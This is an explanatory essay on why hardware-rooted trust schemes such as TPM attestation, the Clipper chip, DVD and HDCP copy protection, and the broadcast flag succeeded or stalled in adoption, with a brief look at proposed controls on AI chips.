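# Why hardware-rooted trust schemes succeed or stall in adoption

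## What hardware-rooted trust is and what counts as adoption

Hardware-rooted trust lets someone check remotely what a device is and what software it runs, using a secret key stored in a chip. Most PCs, phones and cloud servers on sale contain some version of it. Companies use it to keep infected laptops off their networks, film studios to stop viewers copying films, and some camera makers to show that a photograph came from a camera. More recently, researchers and US legislators have proposed it for the chips that train AI models, to check where exported chips end up and what their owners do with them.

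Some of these schemes became so ordinary that most of their users have never heard of them. Others were abandoned within a few years, or sat unused in millions of computers. Explaining the difference requires being clear about what the technology does and, even more, about what "adoption" means.

### Why software cannot vouch for itself

A company can't reliably check whether a laptop is free of malware by running a program on it, because the program gets its information from the laptop's own operating system. A rootkit, which is malware that loads before the antivirus software and has more power over the machine, can falsify that information. According to Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices*, a guide for company administrators, computers with rootkits can appear healthy even while antivirus software is running. Adding a second program to check the first doesn't help, because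 the rootkit can falsify the information it receives too.

Signing the report with a secret key doesn't help much either if the key is stored on the same disk. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), an essay for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, compares this to leaving a safe's combination in the same room as the safe. Malware can copy the key, which then lets its author sign anything from any computer.

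A chip can hold a key and sign data for software without letting the software read the key. Malware can still request signatures, so the chip also needs protected logic that limits what it will sign to a record of the software the machine loaded. Later software can add to this record but can't rewrite it.

Engineers call such a component a root of trust. *Roots of Trust* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as any highly reliable component that performs a critical security function, and adds that many are hardware so that malware cannot tamper with them. In the schemes that matter here, the root of trust is the chip component that holds a secret key, and everything else assumes that this component works correctly. Nothing in the scheme checks the root itself, so anyone who depends on it is taking the manufacturer's word that the design is sound and that the key never leaked.

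### Attestation, step by step

An attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity or the software it runs, which a distant party can check. The relying party is whoever checks the statement and acts on it, such as a bank, a film studio, a news reader or a regulator.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, or has the chip generate one, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate amounts to a promise that the secret half exists only inside a genuine chip of that make.
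2. The relying party sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. The chip signs the nonce together with a measurement of the device's state. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out different if anyone changes even one bit of the software.
4. The relying party checks the signature against the public key, the certificate against a list of manufacturers it trusts, and both against a list of keys that have gone bad. Then it compares the measurement with the values it expected.

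If *s* is the secret key, *n* the nonce and *m* the measurement, the device returns *m* and a signature σ = Sign(*s*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "joined to". Anyone with the public key can confirm that σ fits *n* and *m*, but producing σ requires *s*.

The nonce prevents replays. Without it, an infected laptop could resend the answer it gave last month, when it was clean. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet standards community's description of how attestation should work, points out that the signed values may be much older than the signature. A PC takes most of its measurements at start-up, so a laptop that starts clean at nine and picks up malware at noon can still pass at one.

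As Schoen stressed, a hash identifies software but doesn't show whether the software is trustworthy, so somebody has to keep a list of approved hashes and update it each time the software changes.

Step 1 depends on the factory. If the manufacturer generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, each key exists for a while in readable form. Birkholz and colleagues note that the protection at that point may be anything from a secure area of silicon to a building with locked doors.

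### A laptop asks to join the network

When an employee wants to connect a Windows laptop to the company network, the process Microsoft documents relies on the laptop's trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip or equivalent firmware that stores keys and records what the computer loaded at start-up. Each TPM has a unique built-in key, often with a certificate from the TPM's maker. Using that key directly would let people track the laptop, so Windows creates a second key, which a Microsoft service certifies after establishing that a real TPM holds it.

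When the laptop starts, it sends its signed start-up record to Microsoft's attestation service. The service confirms that the certificate is valid and unrevoked and that the signature matches the record, then returns an encrypted health token. Later, the company's device-management server sends the laptop a nonce. The laptop returns the signed nonce, the token, and a count of how many times it has started. The server checks the nonce and forwards everything to Microsoft's service, which checks the nonce again and confirms that it is all tied to the same key and that the laptop hasn't restarted in the meantime. The company then gets a report that includes whether disk encryption was on and whether the laptop started in a debugging mode. If the report satisfies the company's rules, the laptop gets access. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes the Windows 11 version, which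 also ends with an access system allowing or denying the connection.

The company, which is the relying party, left almost all of the cryptography to a specialist service, so it now trusts Microsoft as well as the chip maker. Even a perfect attestation doesn't settle whether to admit the laptop. A firm may want only the laptops it owns on its network, rather than every healthy laptop of a given make, as Birkholz and colleagues observe.

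If an attacker extracts a key from a chip, signatures made with it are indistinguishable from real ones, so the relying party has to learn from another source that the key is bad. Revocation means declaring a key or device no longer trusted after a compromise. It works only if somebody notices the theft, somebody publishes the fact, and relying parties check. Revocation can also disrupt honest users, from one person when a single laptop's key is revoked to every customer who bought the chip when a manufacturer's certificate is revoked.

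Companies that use attestation may not check it carefully. Microsoft's *Device Health Attestation* gives instructions for companies that run their own attestation server. For machines without internet access, the company has to update its list of trusted TPM makers roughly five to ten times a year, and it may delete any maker it distrusts. The sample configuration in these instructions sets revocation checking to "NoCheck". Administrators can change this, but sample settings tend to end up in production.

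### Shipped, enabled, relied on, enforced

"Adoption" can mean at least four things. A scheme has *shipped* when the hardware is in devices that people buy. It is *enabled* when someone has switched it on. It is *relied on* when a relying party checks the attestation and acts on the result. It is *enforced* when a device that can't produce a good attestation doesn't get access.

The laptop above could stop at any of these. Its TPM might be present but off. Intel's *What Is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* warns buyers that the PC maker may have disabled the module in firmware. The TPM might be on while the attestation feature is not, because Microsoft ships health attestation disabled and relies on management or antivirus software to turn it on. Or the laptop might attest every morning to a server whose administrator never reads the reports. Microsoft states that the attestation service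 only provides information, and that something else has to make and enforce a decision.

Counts of chips sold mislead because they measure only the first stage. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM standard, puts the number of devices with TPMs at over two billion, but that figure is little evidence of whether anyone checks them. It is so high partly because of a Microsoft rule. Since 28 July 2016, according to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, makers of new Windows PC models have had to include the current version, TPM 2.0, and enable it by default. Such a rule can put working TPMs in a great many PCs even if no bank or employer ever asks for an attestation. It also isn't enforcement in the sense used here, because it binds the PC maker and nobody loses access to anything because a check failed. Many TPMs also do useful work without a remote party, such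 as unlocking an encrypted disk when the start-up record looks right.

Almost all modern phones have a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a protected area of the processor that the main operating system cannot read. Bove (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features*, searched the code of 170,550 popular Android apps for calls to features that run in the enclave and found that only 6.7% called them directly. Most use came through ready-made libraries that the developers had included. Bove also found that developers made little use of Protected Confirmation, which phone makers didn't have to support. With this feature, the phone's user approves a message on the screen, and the app receives a signed confirmation that it can pass on to a distant party such as a bank.

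These figures count apps rather than users, though one banking app with fifty million users matters more than a thousand obscure ones. Bove also left out games and preinstalled apps. Surveys of enclave software have similar limits. *SoK* (2023), a systematic review, found 48 enclave applications that had reached users, and *What You Trust Is Insecure* (Niu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 241 open-source projects for the two most common kinds of enclave. Neither number comes close to measuring real use, because the commercial software that relies most on enclaves, such as Google's Widevine copy protection, is closed and mostly undocumented. Chip counts therefore overstate adoption, while counts of public software understate it. The best evidence tends to be inside companies. Microsoft, for example, gives administrators a report of which devices attested when they enrolled and why the others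 failed.

Sometimes nobody relies on a scheme because its results are too inconsistent to use. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) ran Linux systems from 2020 to 2025 in virtual machines with a simulated TPM and recorded every message between the two. What the systems measured varied widely, and on some set-ups with encrypted disks the measurements were too inconsistent for reliable attestation. Those machines would count as shipped and enabled, but a relying party that insisted on matching values would turn away healthy computers.

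One device can also be at different stages of adoption for different relying parties. A phone may have to attest before it plays a film in high definition, but never attest to its owner's employer. Assessing a scheme's adoption therefore requires asking who checks the device and what happens when the check fails.

### Protecting the owner, or constraining the owner

In October 2003, when Microsoft and the Trusted Computing Group were planning to bring attestation to the ordinary PC, Schoen objected that it treats a change made by a virus the same as one the computer's owner makes on purpose. He gave the example of banks that claimed to require Microsoft's browser. Customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Microsoft's, and everything worked. Attestation makes that harmless lie impossible and lets any website with enough market power dictate its visitors' software.

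The developers replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline or turn the TPM off. Schoen answered that declining is not much of a choice if it means losing the service. He was objecting to the enforced stage defined above, which he foresaw well before anyone had reached it on PCs.

Schoen's remedy was "Owner Override", which would let an owner who was physically present at the machine make it produce any attestation she chose, true or not. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still catch tampering that the owner didn't know about. It would no longer stop people cheating in online games or bypassing copy protection. Schoen accepted this, but he reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies had so far resisted the idea.

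The proposal is still a good test of whom a scheme protects. A scheme that would still work with an override protects the owner from outsiders, while one that the override would defeat protects someone else from the owner. A company checking its own laptops passes, because the company holds the override and the employee doesn't. Digital rights management (DRM), which lets media play only on approved devices and under the seller's terms, fails. An employee's personal laptop is harder to classify. The exchange with the company server is the same, but the employee now owns the laptop and may have to choose between running whatever software she likes and reading her work email.

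Birkholz and colleagues' January 2023 description of attestation includes constraining the customer among its representative uses. In one example, a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model inside its products and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves".

The difference matters for security because an owner can attack the device with tools and as much time as she likes. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a checker may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises and distrust the same model in someone else's hands. The difference also matters for adoption, because people will switch on something that protects them, but will switch on something that restricts them only if the relying party controls something they want.

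By this standard, some of the cases count as adopted, some do not, and some have changed status. The Clipper chip of 1993 encrypted phone calls but gave the US government a way to decrypt them. Film and television companies tried to control copying through disc copy protection and the broadcast flag. TPMs began shipping in PCs around 2000 and went mostly unused for years, but Windows 11 and several online games later required them. Phones and streaming services made protected hardware common. Intel added secure enclaves, called SGX, to its PC chips, then dropped them from newer ones. Cloud providers adopted confidential computing, which runs a customer's work inside enclaves so that the cloud operator cannot read it. Camera makers have tried since 2002 to sell cameras that sign their photographs.

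Proposed mechanisms for AI chips range from location verification, which checks that a chip is roughly at the location given by its owner or export licence, to limits on what the chip may compute. The United States has been debating since May 2025 whether to require tracking of the chips it exports. In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose one of the more restrictive designs, a guarantee processor that monitors an AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure. They argue that verifying past use only requires that tampering with many devices would leave evidence, but that to guarantee future use, the enclosure should be able to disable the chip permanently before its owner can get in.

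## 1993–2010: The Clipper chip, disc copy protection and the broadcast flag

The Clipper chip, DVD copy protection and the broadcast flag all restricted the hardware's owners, so their backers couldn't rely on buyers to demand them. The US government bought Clipper phones and eased export rules for them. Film studios wanted every company whose players could show their discs to sign a contract. Broadcasters asked a regulator to require the flag in digital televisions. Only the studios got their technology into nearly every device it was meant for, and it stayed there after hackers broke it.

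### A telephone with a key for the police

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with the same box. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and AT&T agreed to build it into the product in place of ordinary encryption. The government announced the chip in April 1993.

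Clipper relied on key escrow, which means depositing a copy of a secret key with a third party. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) sets out the design:

1. Each chip left the factory with its own secret unit key. One part of a copy went to the Commerce Department and the other to the Treasury.
2. For each call, the two devices agreed on a fresh session key and encrypted the conversation with it, using a secret NSA algorithm called Skipjack.
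3. The chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the session key.
4. Police tapping the line could open the LEAF with a "family key" common to all the chips and read the serial number. With a court order, they could then collect both parts of the unit key and recover the session key.

The LEAF was Enc(*F*, serial ‖ Enc(*U*, *K*) ‖ *c*), where *K* is the session key, *U* the unit key, *F* the family key and *c* a checksum. A chip would not decrypt a call until it received a LEAF that looked valid, so callers couldn't leave it out.

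In February 1994 the government made the Clipper design a voluntary standard for federal agencies. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that nearly all of the 298 comments from companies and individuals opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of them by email, so the count is better evidence of an effective campaign than of public opinion. The commenters doubted that the government could guard the keys independently, and that anyone should trust the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, without being able to inspect it. NIST answered that Skipjack had to stay secret because companies would otherwise build compatible devices without the escrow.

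Two hundred individuals also wanted a guarantee that the standard wasn't a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose a ban. But EPIC, the privacy group that obtained the FBI's files, concludes in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* that the bureau believed Clipper-type encryption had to be mandatory.

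Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found the best-known flaw in 1994 using a sample card from the NSA that had the same escrow design. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether a LEAF contained the right session key. It could only test the 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A computer could try fake LEAFs until one passed. Two people could then encrypt their conversation with Skipjack at full strength, and police couldn't use the escrow system to decrypt it.

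The *New York Times* put the finding on its front page. The finding undermined the government's only reason for preferring Clipper to ordinary encryption, though it didn't expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. NIST (1994) replied that the design had still met its basic objective of combining secure calls with lawful wiretaps. That is a fair answer for careless criminals, but careful ones didn't need Blaze's trick because they could use encryption without escrow.

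Few people bought or used the Clipper phones. According to a memo from early 1993, published by EPIC (1993), the government planned to buy 9,000 AT&T devices at about $1,000 each, probably with money from asset forfeitures. By early 1996, according to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units in all, including models without Clipper. If the government bought all 9,000, everyone else bought at most 6,000. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's caption for a Flickr photo, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

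### Why the government gave up on escrow

Blaze argues that key escrow would have failed even without his discovery, because a database of everyone's keys was too attractive a target and because software was becoming able to encrypt for almost nothing. Clipper made encryption expensive again by requiring a dedicated chip, which Crypto Museum says initially cost $26 once programmed, not including the rest of the phone.

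Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven people from government, industry and campaign groups about why the escrow policy ended. Most gave the greatest weight to industry's warning that foreigners wouldn't buy products whose keys the US government held. Software publishers had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, against 133 American ones. Walker (1994), who sat on a NIST group looking for alternatives to Clipper, made a similar point when he testified against the escrow plan and the export controls.

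In 1996 the administration proposed a compromise in which private firms would hold the keys. It renamed the idea "key recovery" and offered companies two years of easier exports if they promised to build it in. More than fifty eventually joined an alliance to do so, though some may never have meant to deliver. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to back escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. Jarvis and Martin date the policy's end to about that time. By the end of the decade the government had also relaxed the export rules.

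None of the eleven called Blaze's flaw decisive, and the policy lasted another three years after he exposed it, so the popular story that he ended Clipper is hard to defend. But these are a few people's memories after more than two decades, and one of them, Jim Bidzos, had run an encryption company that lobbied against the policy. Richard George, a former NSA official, disagreed with the majority and credited court rulings on free speech. The claim about lost exports was clearly persuasive, but it may not have been true. Stewart Baker, once the NSA's top lawyer, said that nobody had looked at it closely.

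The same escrow technology had better prospects inside the Defense Department. The National Research Council reports that the NSA invited bids for 750,000 encryption cards containing it, for the department's messaging system. A department can tell its staff what to use, as a company can with its own laptops. The government could not require private telephone buyers to use escrow, and it offered them nothing they couldn't get without it.

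### Films only for players with a licence

Film studios did have something that player makers needed. But Marks and Turnbull (1999) explain in *Technical Protection Measures* that a studio can't protect a film by itself, because the player has to recognise the protection and enforce it. Either a law must make manufacturers cooperate or the industries must negotiate a contract. They wrote as insiders, since Marks was a lawyer at Time Warner and Turnbull represented the electronics company Matsushita.

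They add that the best time to introduce protection is with a new format. Music CDs were unencrypted, and if record companies had started encrypting them, existing players couldn't have played the new discs. There were no existing DVD players to support when that format went on sale in 1996.

Studios encrypted most of their DVDs with the Content Scramble System, or CSS. Each licensed manufacturer received a secret player key. Each protected disc stored about 400 encrypted copies of its own key, one for each possible player key, so any licensed player could unlock one copy and then decrypt the film. CSS had no attestation in the full sense described earlier, since no remote party checked the player's software. A working key took the place of proof that the manufacturer had signed the licence.

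Much of the control over DVD players came from contracts. Manufacturers already needed licences for the patents on the DVD format. To get the CSS keys as well, they had to agree to block discs from other regions, add copy protection to the analogue output and keep the decrypted film away from unprotected digital outputs. Encryption doesn't require any of this, but manufacturers accepted it because a player that couldn't show Hollywood films was nearly worthless.

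Congress backed the arrangement in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which banned both breaking an access control and distributing tools for doing so. Marks and Turnbull considered the ban on tools essential because few people would crack a disc themselves, but many would use a program that did it for them. With a narrow exception for analogue video recorders, the act did not require manufacturers to build in any particular protection. It made bypassing the contract legally risky, but the studios still had to persuade manufacturers to sign it.

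### Three breaks and what revocation could repair

In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. They had obtained a key from a PC software player whose maker had failed to hide it properly. In principle the studios could revoke a player key by leaving its entry off future discs. But CSS keys were only 40 bits long, the limit US rules then set for exportable encryption, and the algorithm was weak. Others soon found ways to decrypt discs without the stolen key, so revoking it would have achieved little.

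The remaining protection was legal. In August 2000 a federal court in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from distributing DeCSS, rejecting the argument that CSS was too weak to count as an "effective" lock. In May 2007 Helsinki District Court took the opposite view, finding that CSS was no longer "effective" under Finland's version of the European rules because anyone could find programs to defeat it (Välimäki, 2009). This was a single trial court's ruling, and discs sold in Finland remained encrypted.

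High-definition discs arrived in 2006 with AACS (Advanced Access Content System), which the industry had designed so that it could revoke players. Every disc carries a block of data that a player combines with its own keys to compute the key for the film. The licensing body can write a new block that works for every player except the ones it wants to exclude.

Hackers soon extracted keys from software players again, and by early 2007 one of the keys had spread widely online. In April the licensing body revoked the affected players, and their users had to download an update before they could watch new releases. This was about as little disruption as revocation can cause, because software players can be updated by download. If the keys had come from a popular living-room player, revoking them could have left its owners unable to play new films. Revocation also did not protect discs already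 in the shops, and by the end of May hackers had a key for the new ones.

A third system, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), protects video sent over the cable between player and television. Each device proves to the other that it has a licensed key, and they encrypt the picture. The AACS licence required HDCP or another approved protection on digital outputs, so a television with neither couldn't show a high-definition disc properly over that cable.

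*Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, explains that a central authority derived every device's private key from a single master key, essentially a table of secret numbers *M*. If the player's public key is *a* and the television's is *b*, the authority gives the player the private key *aᵀM* and the television *Mb*. Each device multiplies its private key by the other's public key to get the same shared secret, *aᵀMb*. The arithmetic is quick enough for cheap chips, but each private key also reveals a little of *M*. Researchers had warned in 2001, CITP notes, that a modest number of device keys would be enough to reconstruct the whole table.

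In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online. Intel, which had designed HDCP, confirmed on 16 September that the key was genuine, according to Silicon UK. The licensing authority could revoke a compromised device's key, but, as Softpedia's *Intel Not Very Concerned About HDCP Copy Protection Crack* points out, anyone with the master key could make unlimited new ones. Fixing this meant replacing the scheme. Later versions of HDCP use different cryptography, which older televisions can't simply switch to.

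### Why the breaks did not stop adoption

DVD sales grew for several years after DeCSS, and manufacturers kept licensing HDCP after its master key leaked. One reason is that the studios had never needed perfect secrecy. Two months after DeCSS appeared, Marks and Turnbull conceded that protection could do little more than "keep honest people honest". Most people bought DVDs for convenience, and the law kept copying tools out of ordinary shops, but not off the internet.

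Manufacturers' incentives barely changed. A company selling televisions under its own name in the United States could now make HDCP keys for free, but it would have risked a lawsuit and worse relations with the rest of the industry to save a licence fee. CITP predicted that the big manufacturers would keep paying, and called HDCP "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". Intel's spokesman, quoted by TechPowerUp, likewise said that HDCP would "remain effective", given the large number of licensed devices already in use.

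The harm from a break also depended on how easily people could use it. DeCSS was a program that anyone could download. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010), exploiting the HDCP leak would take custom hardware, so the likely threat was a black market in devices rather than a free program. Pirates had little need for such devices, since they could copy the film from the disc.

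These cases are weak evidence that the technology prevented much copying. DVDs might have sold just as well without CSS, but nobody can test that. The studios demonstrably gained control over what manufacturers built, and they kept it after the secrets got out.

### The broadcast flag

Digital television posed a similar problem, but broadcasters couldn't use the same solution. They sent their programmes unencrypted, and the digital sets people already owned couldn't have shown encrypted ones. The proposed answer was a broadcast flag, a code in the signal marking programmes that receivers should not redistribute, for instance over the internet. A set that ignored the flag would still show a perfect picture, so manufacturers had no reason to sign an agreement to honour it, and the scheme needed a legal order.

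In November 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, ordered that receivers made from 1 July 2005 onwards recognise and obey the broadcast flag. Viacom had threatened to stop broadcasting CBS in high definition without a flag requirement, according to Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag*. Thousands of people had written to object, and critics argued that the flag would be costly and wouldn't work. The FCC admitted that mass copying of digital broadcasts was "not imminent", but wanted to act before it was.

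Nine library and consumer groups sued the FCC over the broadcast flag rule. To show that the rule would harm a real person, they cited the case of a librarian at North Carolina State University who helped a lecturer put clips of a Spanish-language talk show online for students. Judge Edwards (2005), writing for a unanimous court in *American Library Association v. FCC*, accepted this and struck down the rule on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers would have had to comply.

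The court decided only whether the FCC had the authority to impose the flag, not whether the flag was good policy or conflicted with copyright law. Congress had never expressly granted that authority, so the agency relied on its "ancillary" power to regulate matters connected with its duties. That power covers only communication by wire and radio. As Edwards pointed out, the flag had no effect until the broadcast was over. A television set that has finished receiving a programme is no longer communicating by radio, so the FCC had no authority over what it did next.

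The broadcasters said they would go to Congress, and TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* quotes their association's president warning that viewers "may lose access to the very best programming". Congress never passed the law they wanted, and high-definition programmes stayed on free television anyway. The threat was probably never very credible, since the networks depended on advertising and would have lost viewers by carrying it out. Studios could lose much less money by withholding films from a disc format that nobody yet owned.

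### Music drops its locks

By then record companies had been trying to protect music for years, with the handicap Marks and Turnbull had identified. In 2005 Sony BMG sold CDs that secretly installed copy protection on customers' Windows PCs and hid it with a rootkit, and the company had to recall them. The labels insisted on DRM for downloads from the start. Apple's iTunes store, which opened in 2003, used a DRM system that Apple refused to license to rival makers of music players.

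In February 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter urging the record labels to stop requiring copy protection on downloads. He wrote that in 2006 they had sold over 20 billion songs on unprotected CDs and fewer than 2 billion as protected downloads. EMI began selling unprotected songs through Apple that May. By January 2008 Amazon was selling unprotected songs from all four major labels, and a year later Apple announced that it would do the same.

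Jobs's figures suggest one reason film studios did not follow. Locking a download is pointless if shops sell the same song on an unlocked CD, but studios had encrypted most of their films on disc since the DVD began. DeCSS weakens this explanation, because by 2007 anyone who wanted to could copy a DVD. However, that required an illegal program, whereas people could copy a CD with the software that came with their computer.

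The labels' relationship with Apple probably mattered at least as much. The only portable players that could play iTunes songs with DRM were Apple's, so each sale tied the customer more closely to a shop that was already powerful enough to hold the labels to a single price. Selling unprotected files let Amazon compete for iPod owners. The timing fits this explanation. Universal, Warner and Sony BMG all gave Amazon unprotected songs well before they gave them to Apple, and Apple's 2009 deal included the flexible prices the labels had wanted. Film studios had no such problem with their own DRM. Any manufacturer could license CSS, so a disc bought in one shop played on machines from dozens of competing companies, at least within its region, and most customers never noticed the copy protection.

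Another explanation is that DRM suits renting better than selling. A shop has little left to enforce after selling a song outright, but a rental has to stop working when the customer stops paying. The best evidence comes from music, where subscription services such as Rhapsody and Napster kept their DRM while download shops were abandoning theirs. Film companies made much of their money from rentals and timed releases, so they had more to lose from files that never expired. Their business was also about to move to phones and streaming, where nearly everything is rented.

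## 1999–2012: TPMs ship in PCs and go mostly unused

While film studios were signing up makers of DVD players, the PC industry was designing a root of trust that any program could use. In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) to write a standard for it, which led to the TPM. By September 2011 more than 500 million PCs contained a TPM (Wilson, 2011, *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*). Most of the companies that owned these PCs hadn't turned the TPMs on.

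### A smart card on the motherboard

IBM began selling business PCs with a security chip in 1999, eWeek reported. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, by Safford of IBM Research (2002), describes that early chip as basically a smart card attached to the motherboard, which saved customers the cost of separate cards and readers. Other companies were developing similar products, so the companies had good reason to agree on a single design.

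Intel may also have wanted partners. It had planned to build such functions into its main processors, and began by giving each Pentium III a serial number that software could read. The public reacted badly. Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, suggests that Intel then formed the alliance to "seek safety in numbers". The alliance published its first specification in 2000, and IBM was selling ThinkPad laptops with a matching chip by May 2002. The Trusted Computing Group took over the alliance's work in 2003.

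Safford stresses that the chip only responds to requests. It can't run software or stop other software from running, and its owner can switch it off or reset it.

### How the chip records a start-up

The start-up record relies on a technique called measured boot. The TPM has a set of registers that return to a fixed value, usually zero, each time the computer restarts. Software can't write to these registers directly. It can only ask the TPM to mix in another measurement, using a formula that the security blog Unmitigated Risk gives as:

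new register value = hash(old register value ‖ new measurement)

Suppose a computer loads its firmware, then a boot loader, then the core of the operating system. Their measurements are *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃*, and the register starts at 0.

1. A small, fixed piece of start-up code measures the firmware and then runs it. The register becomes *R₁* = hash(0 ‖ *m₁*).
2. The firmware measures the boot loader and then runs it, giving *R₂* = hash(*R₁* ‖ *m₂*).
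3. The boot loader measures the operating system and then runs it, giving *R₃* = hash(*R₂* ‖ *m₃*).

A toy example shows how changing one component changes the register's final value. Instead of computing a real hash, it multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 0, measurements of 12, 45 and 30 take the register to 12, then 28, then 24. If a rootkit alters the boot loader and changes its measurement from 45 to 46, the register goes to 12, then 29, then 31, even though the operating system is the same.

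By step 3 the infected boot loader is running, so it can misreport what it loads next. In the toy version it could report 23 instead of 30, which would bring the register back to 24 and hide the infection. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a value with a real cryptographic hash. The computer also keeps an ordinary list of its measurements, so a relying party can redo the calculation and see which component changed.

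Besides signing the register values for attestation, the TPM can "seal" data, encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only when the registers hold chosen values. Sealing works on a single computer with no relying party, and it proved much more popular than attestation.

### What Palladium would have added

A start-up record reveals little about a banking program opened three hours later. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to protect individual programs while they were running. A small, separate security kernel called the Nexus would run beside Windows on the same PC. Schoen describes a design in which programs would run in "curtained" memory that even Windows couldn't read, and a protected path from the keyboard and to the screen would defeat software that recorded keystrokes or copied the display. The design also included sealed storage and attestation for particular programs.

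Palladium required new processors and other hardware as well as new software. When Safford wrote in October 2002, it wasn't clear whether Palladium would use the alliance's chip. Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base and had aimed to release it in 2004, but never shipped the full design. The main part to reach customers was disk encryption.

### The fight over who controls the PC

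Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that the combined system would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. Disney could send a film only to computers that attested to running an approved player, and the player could charge for each viewing or block playback in some countries.

Anderson worried more about ordinary documents than about films. In 2003, a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office only had to install a rival program, train its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it documents locked to Office, it would need each client's permission to move those documents. Anderson cited an economists' argument that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. If so, Microsoft stood to gain far more from lock-in than from catching people who copied music.

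Schoen made a similar argument about Samba, a free program that lets non-Windows servers share files with Windows PCs. Its developers had reverse-engineered Microsoft's protocol. With attestation, a Windows machine could refuse to communicate with any software that Microsoft hadn't written, however well it imitated the original.

In *Can you trust your computer?*, Stallman (2002), the founder of the free software movement, accused film and record companies, Microsoft and Intel of planning to make people's computers obey the companies instead of their owners. He called the technology "treacherous computing". He warned that documents might vanish on remote instructions, and that reading the terms first would not protect users, because a company could change them once people depended on its program like addicts who are "hooked".

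Safford answered that the critics had confused the chip with Palladium and with DRM. He called DRM "stupid" because it could never work and took away rights that consumers already had. But he thought condemning the chip because it might be used for DRM made as little sense as banning encryption because terrorists might use it. The chip protected its owner's keys from viruses, and it was badly suited to DRM because its designers hadn't tried to make it resist physical attacks by the owner.

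Safford was right about the chip IBM was selling. Anderson had written that it checked hardware against an approved list and software against a list of revoked serial numbers, but Safford pointed out that the specification contained neither check. In his August 2003 version, Anderson attributed these checks to the Nexus in Microsoft's Palladium instead. Safford's correction did not answer Anderson's main objection, because Anderson and Schoen were mostly worried about the whole system Microsoft planned to build, and Safford explicitly declined to defend Palladium.

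Like Schoen, Anderson rejected the reply that owners could just turn the chip off. He argued that doing so would cut them off from their own protected files, and perhaps their bank accounts, and that by 2008 the consequences might be "simply intolerable". But years later most companies still had the TPMs in their PCs turned off and were losing very little by it. His forecast depended on banks, film companies and software makers demanding attestation, which they had not done.

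The Trusted Computing Group made some concessions. It drafted principles for how companies should use the technology, though EFF (2004) complained that such principles should shape the design rather than follow it. The version published in December 2005 recommended that manufacturers ship TPMs so that users had to opt in.

### Proving a chip is genuine without identifying it

Another objection was that websites could track a computer by its TPM's built-in key. The alliance's first solution was to have a company, called a privacy certification authority, check the built-in key and then certify a temporary one. This company had to be constantly available, and if it shared its records with a website, the website could identify the computer.

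Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, offered a scheme in which nobody holds such records. In simplified form:

1. The TPM chooses a secret number *f*. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, confirms that the TPM is genuine and signs *f* without seeing it.
2. To attest, the TPM proves that it knows a number with a valid signature from the issuer, but reveals neither the number nor the signature.
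3. It also sends *N* = *ζᶠ* mod *p*, where *p* is a large prime and *ζ* is a public number, and proves that it used the same *f*.

If *ζ* is random each time, nobody can tell whether two attestations came from the same TPM. If the user and the website agree to calculate *ζ* from the website's name, *N* is the same on every visit and serves as a pseudonym for that site alone. If someone extracts *f* from a chip and publishes it, any website can calculate *ζᶠ* and reject attestations whose *N* matches it.

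Anonymity makes revocation harder, though. If a thief extracts *f* and keeps it private, websites have no copy of it to check against. They could use pseudonyms and watch for one that appears suspiciously often, but that gives up some privacy.

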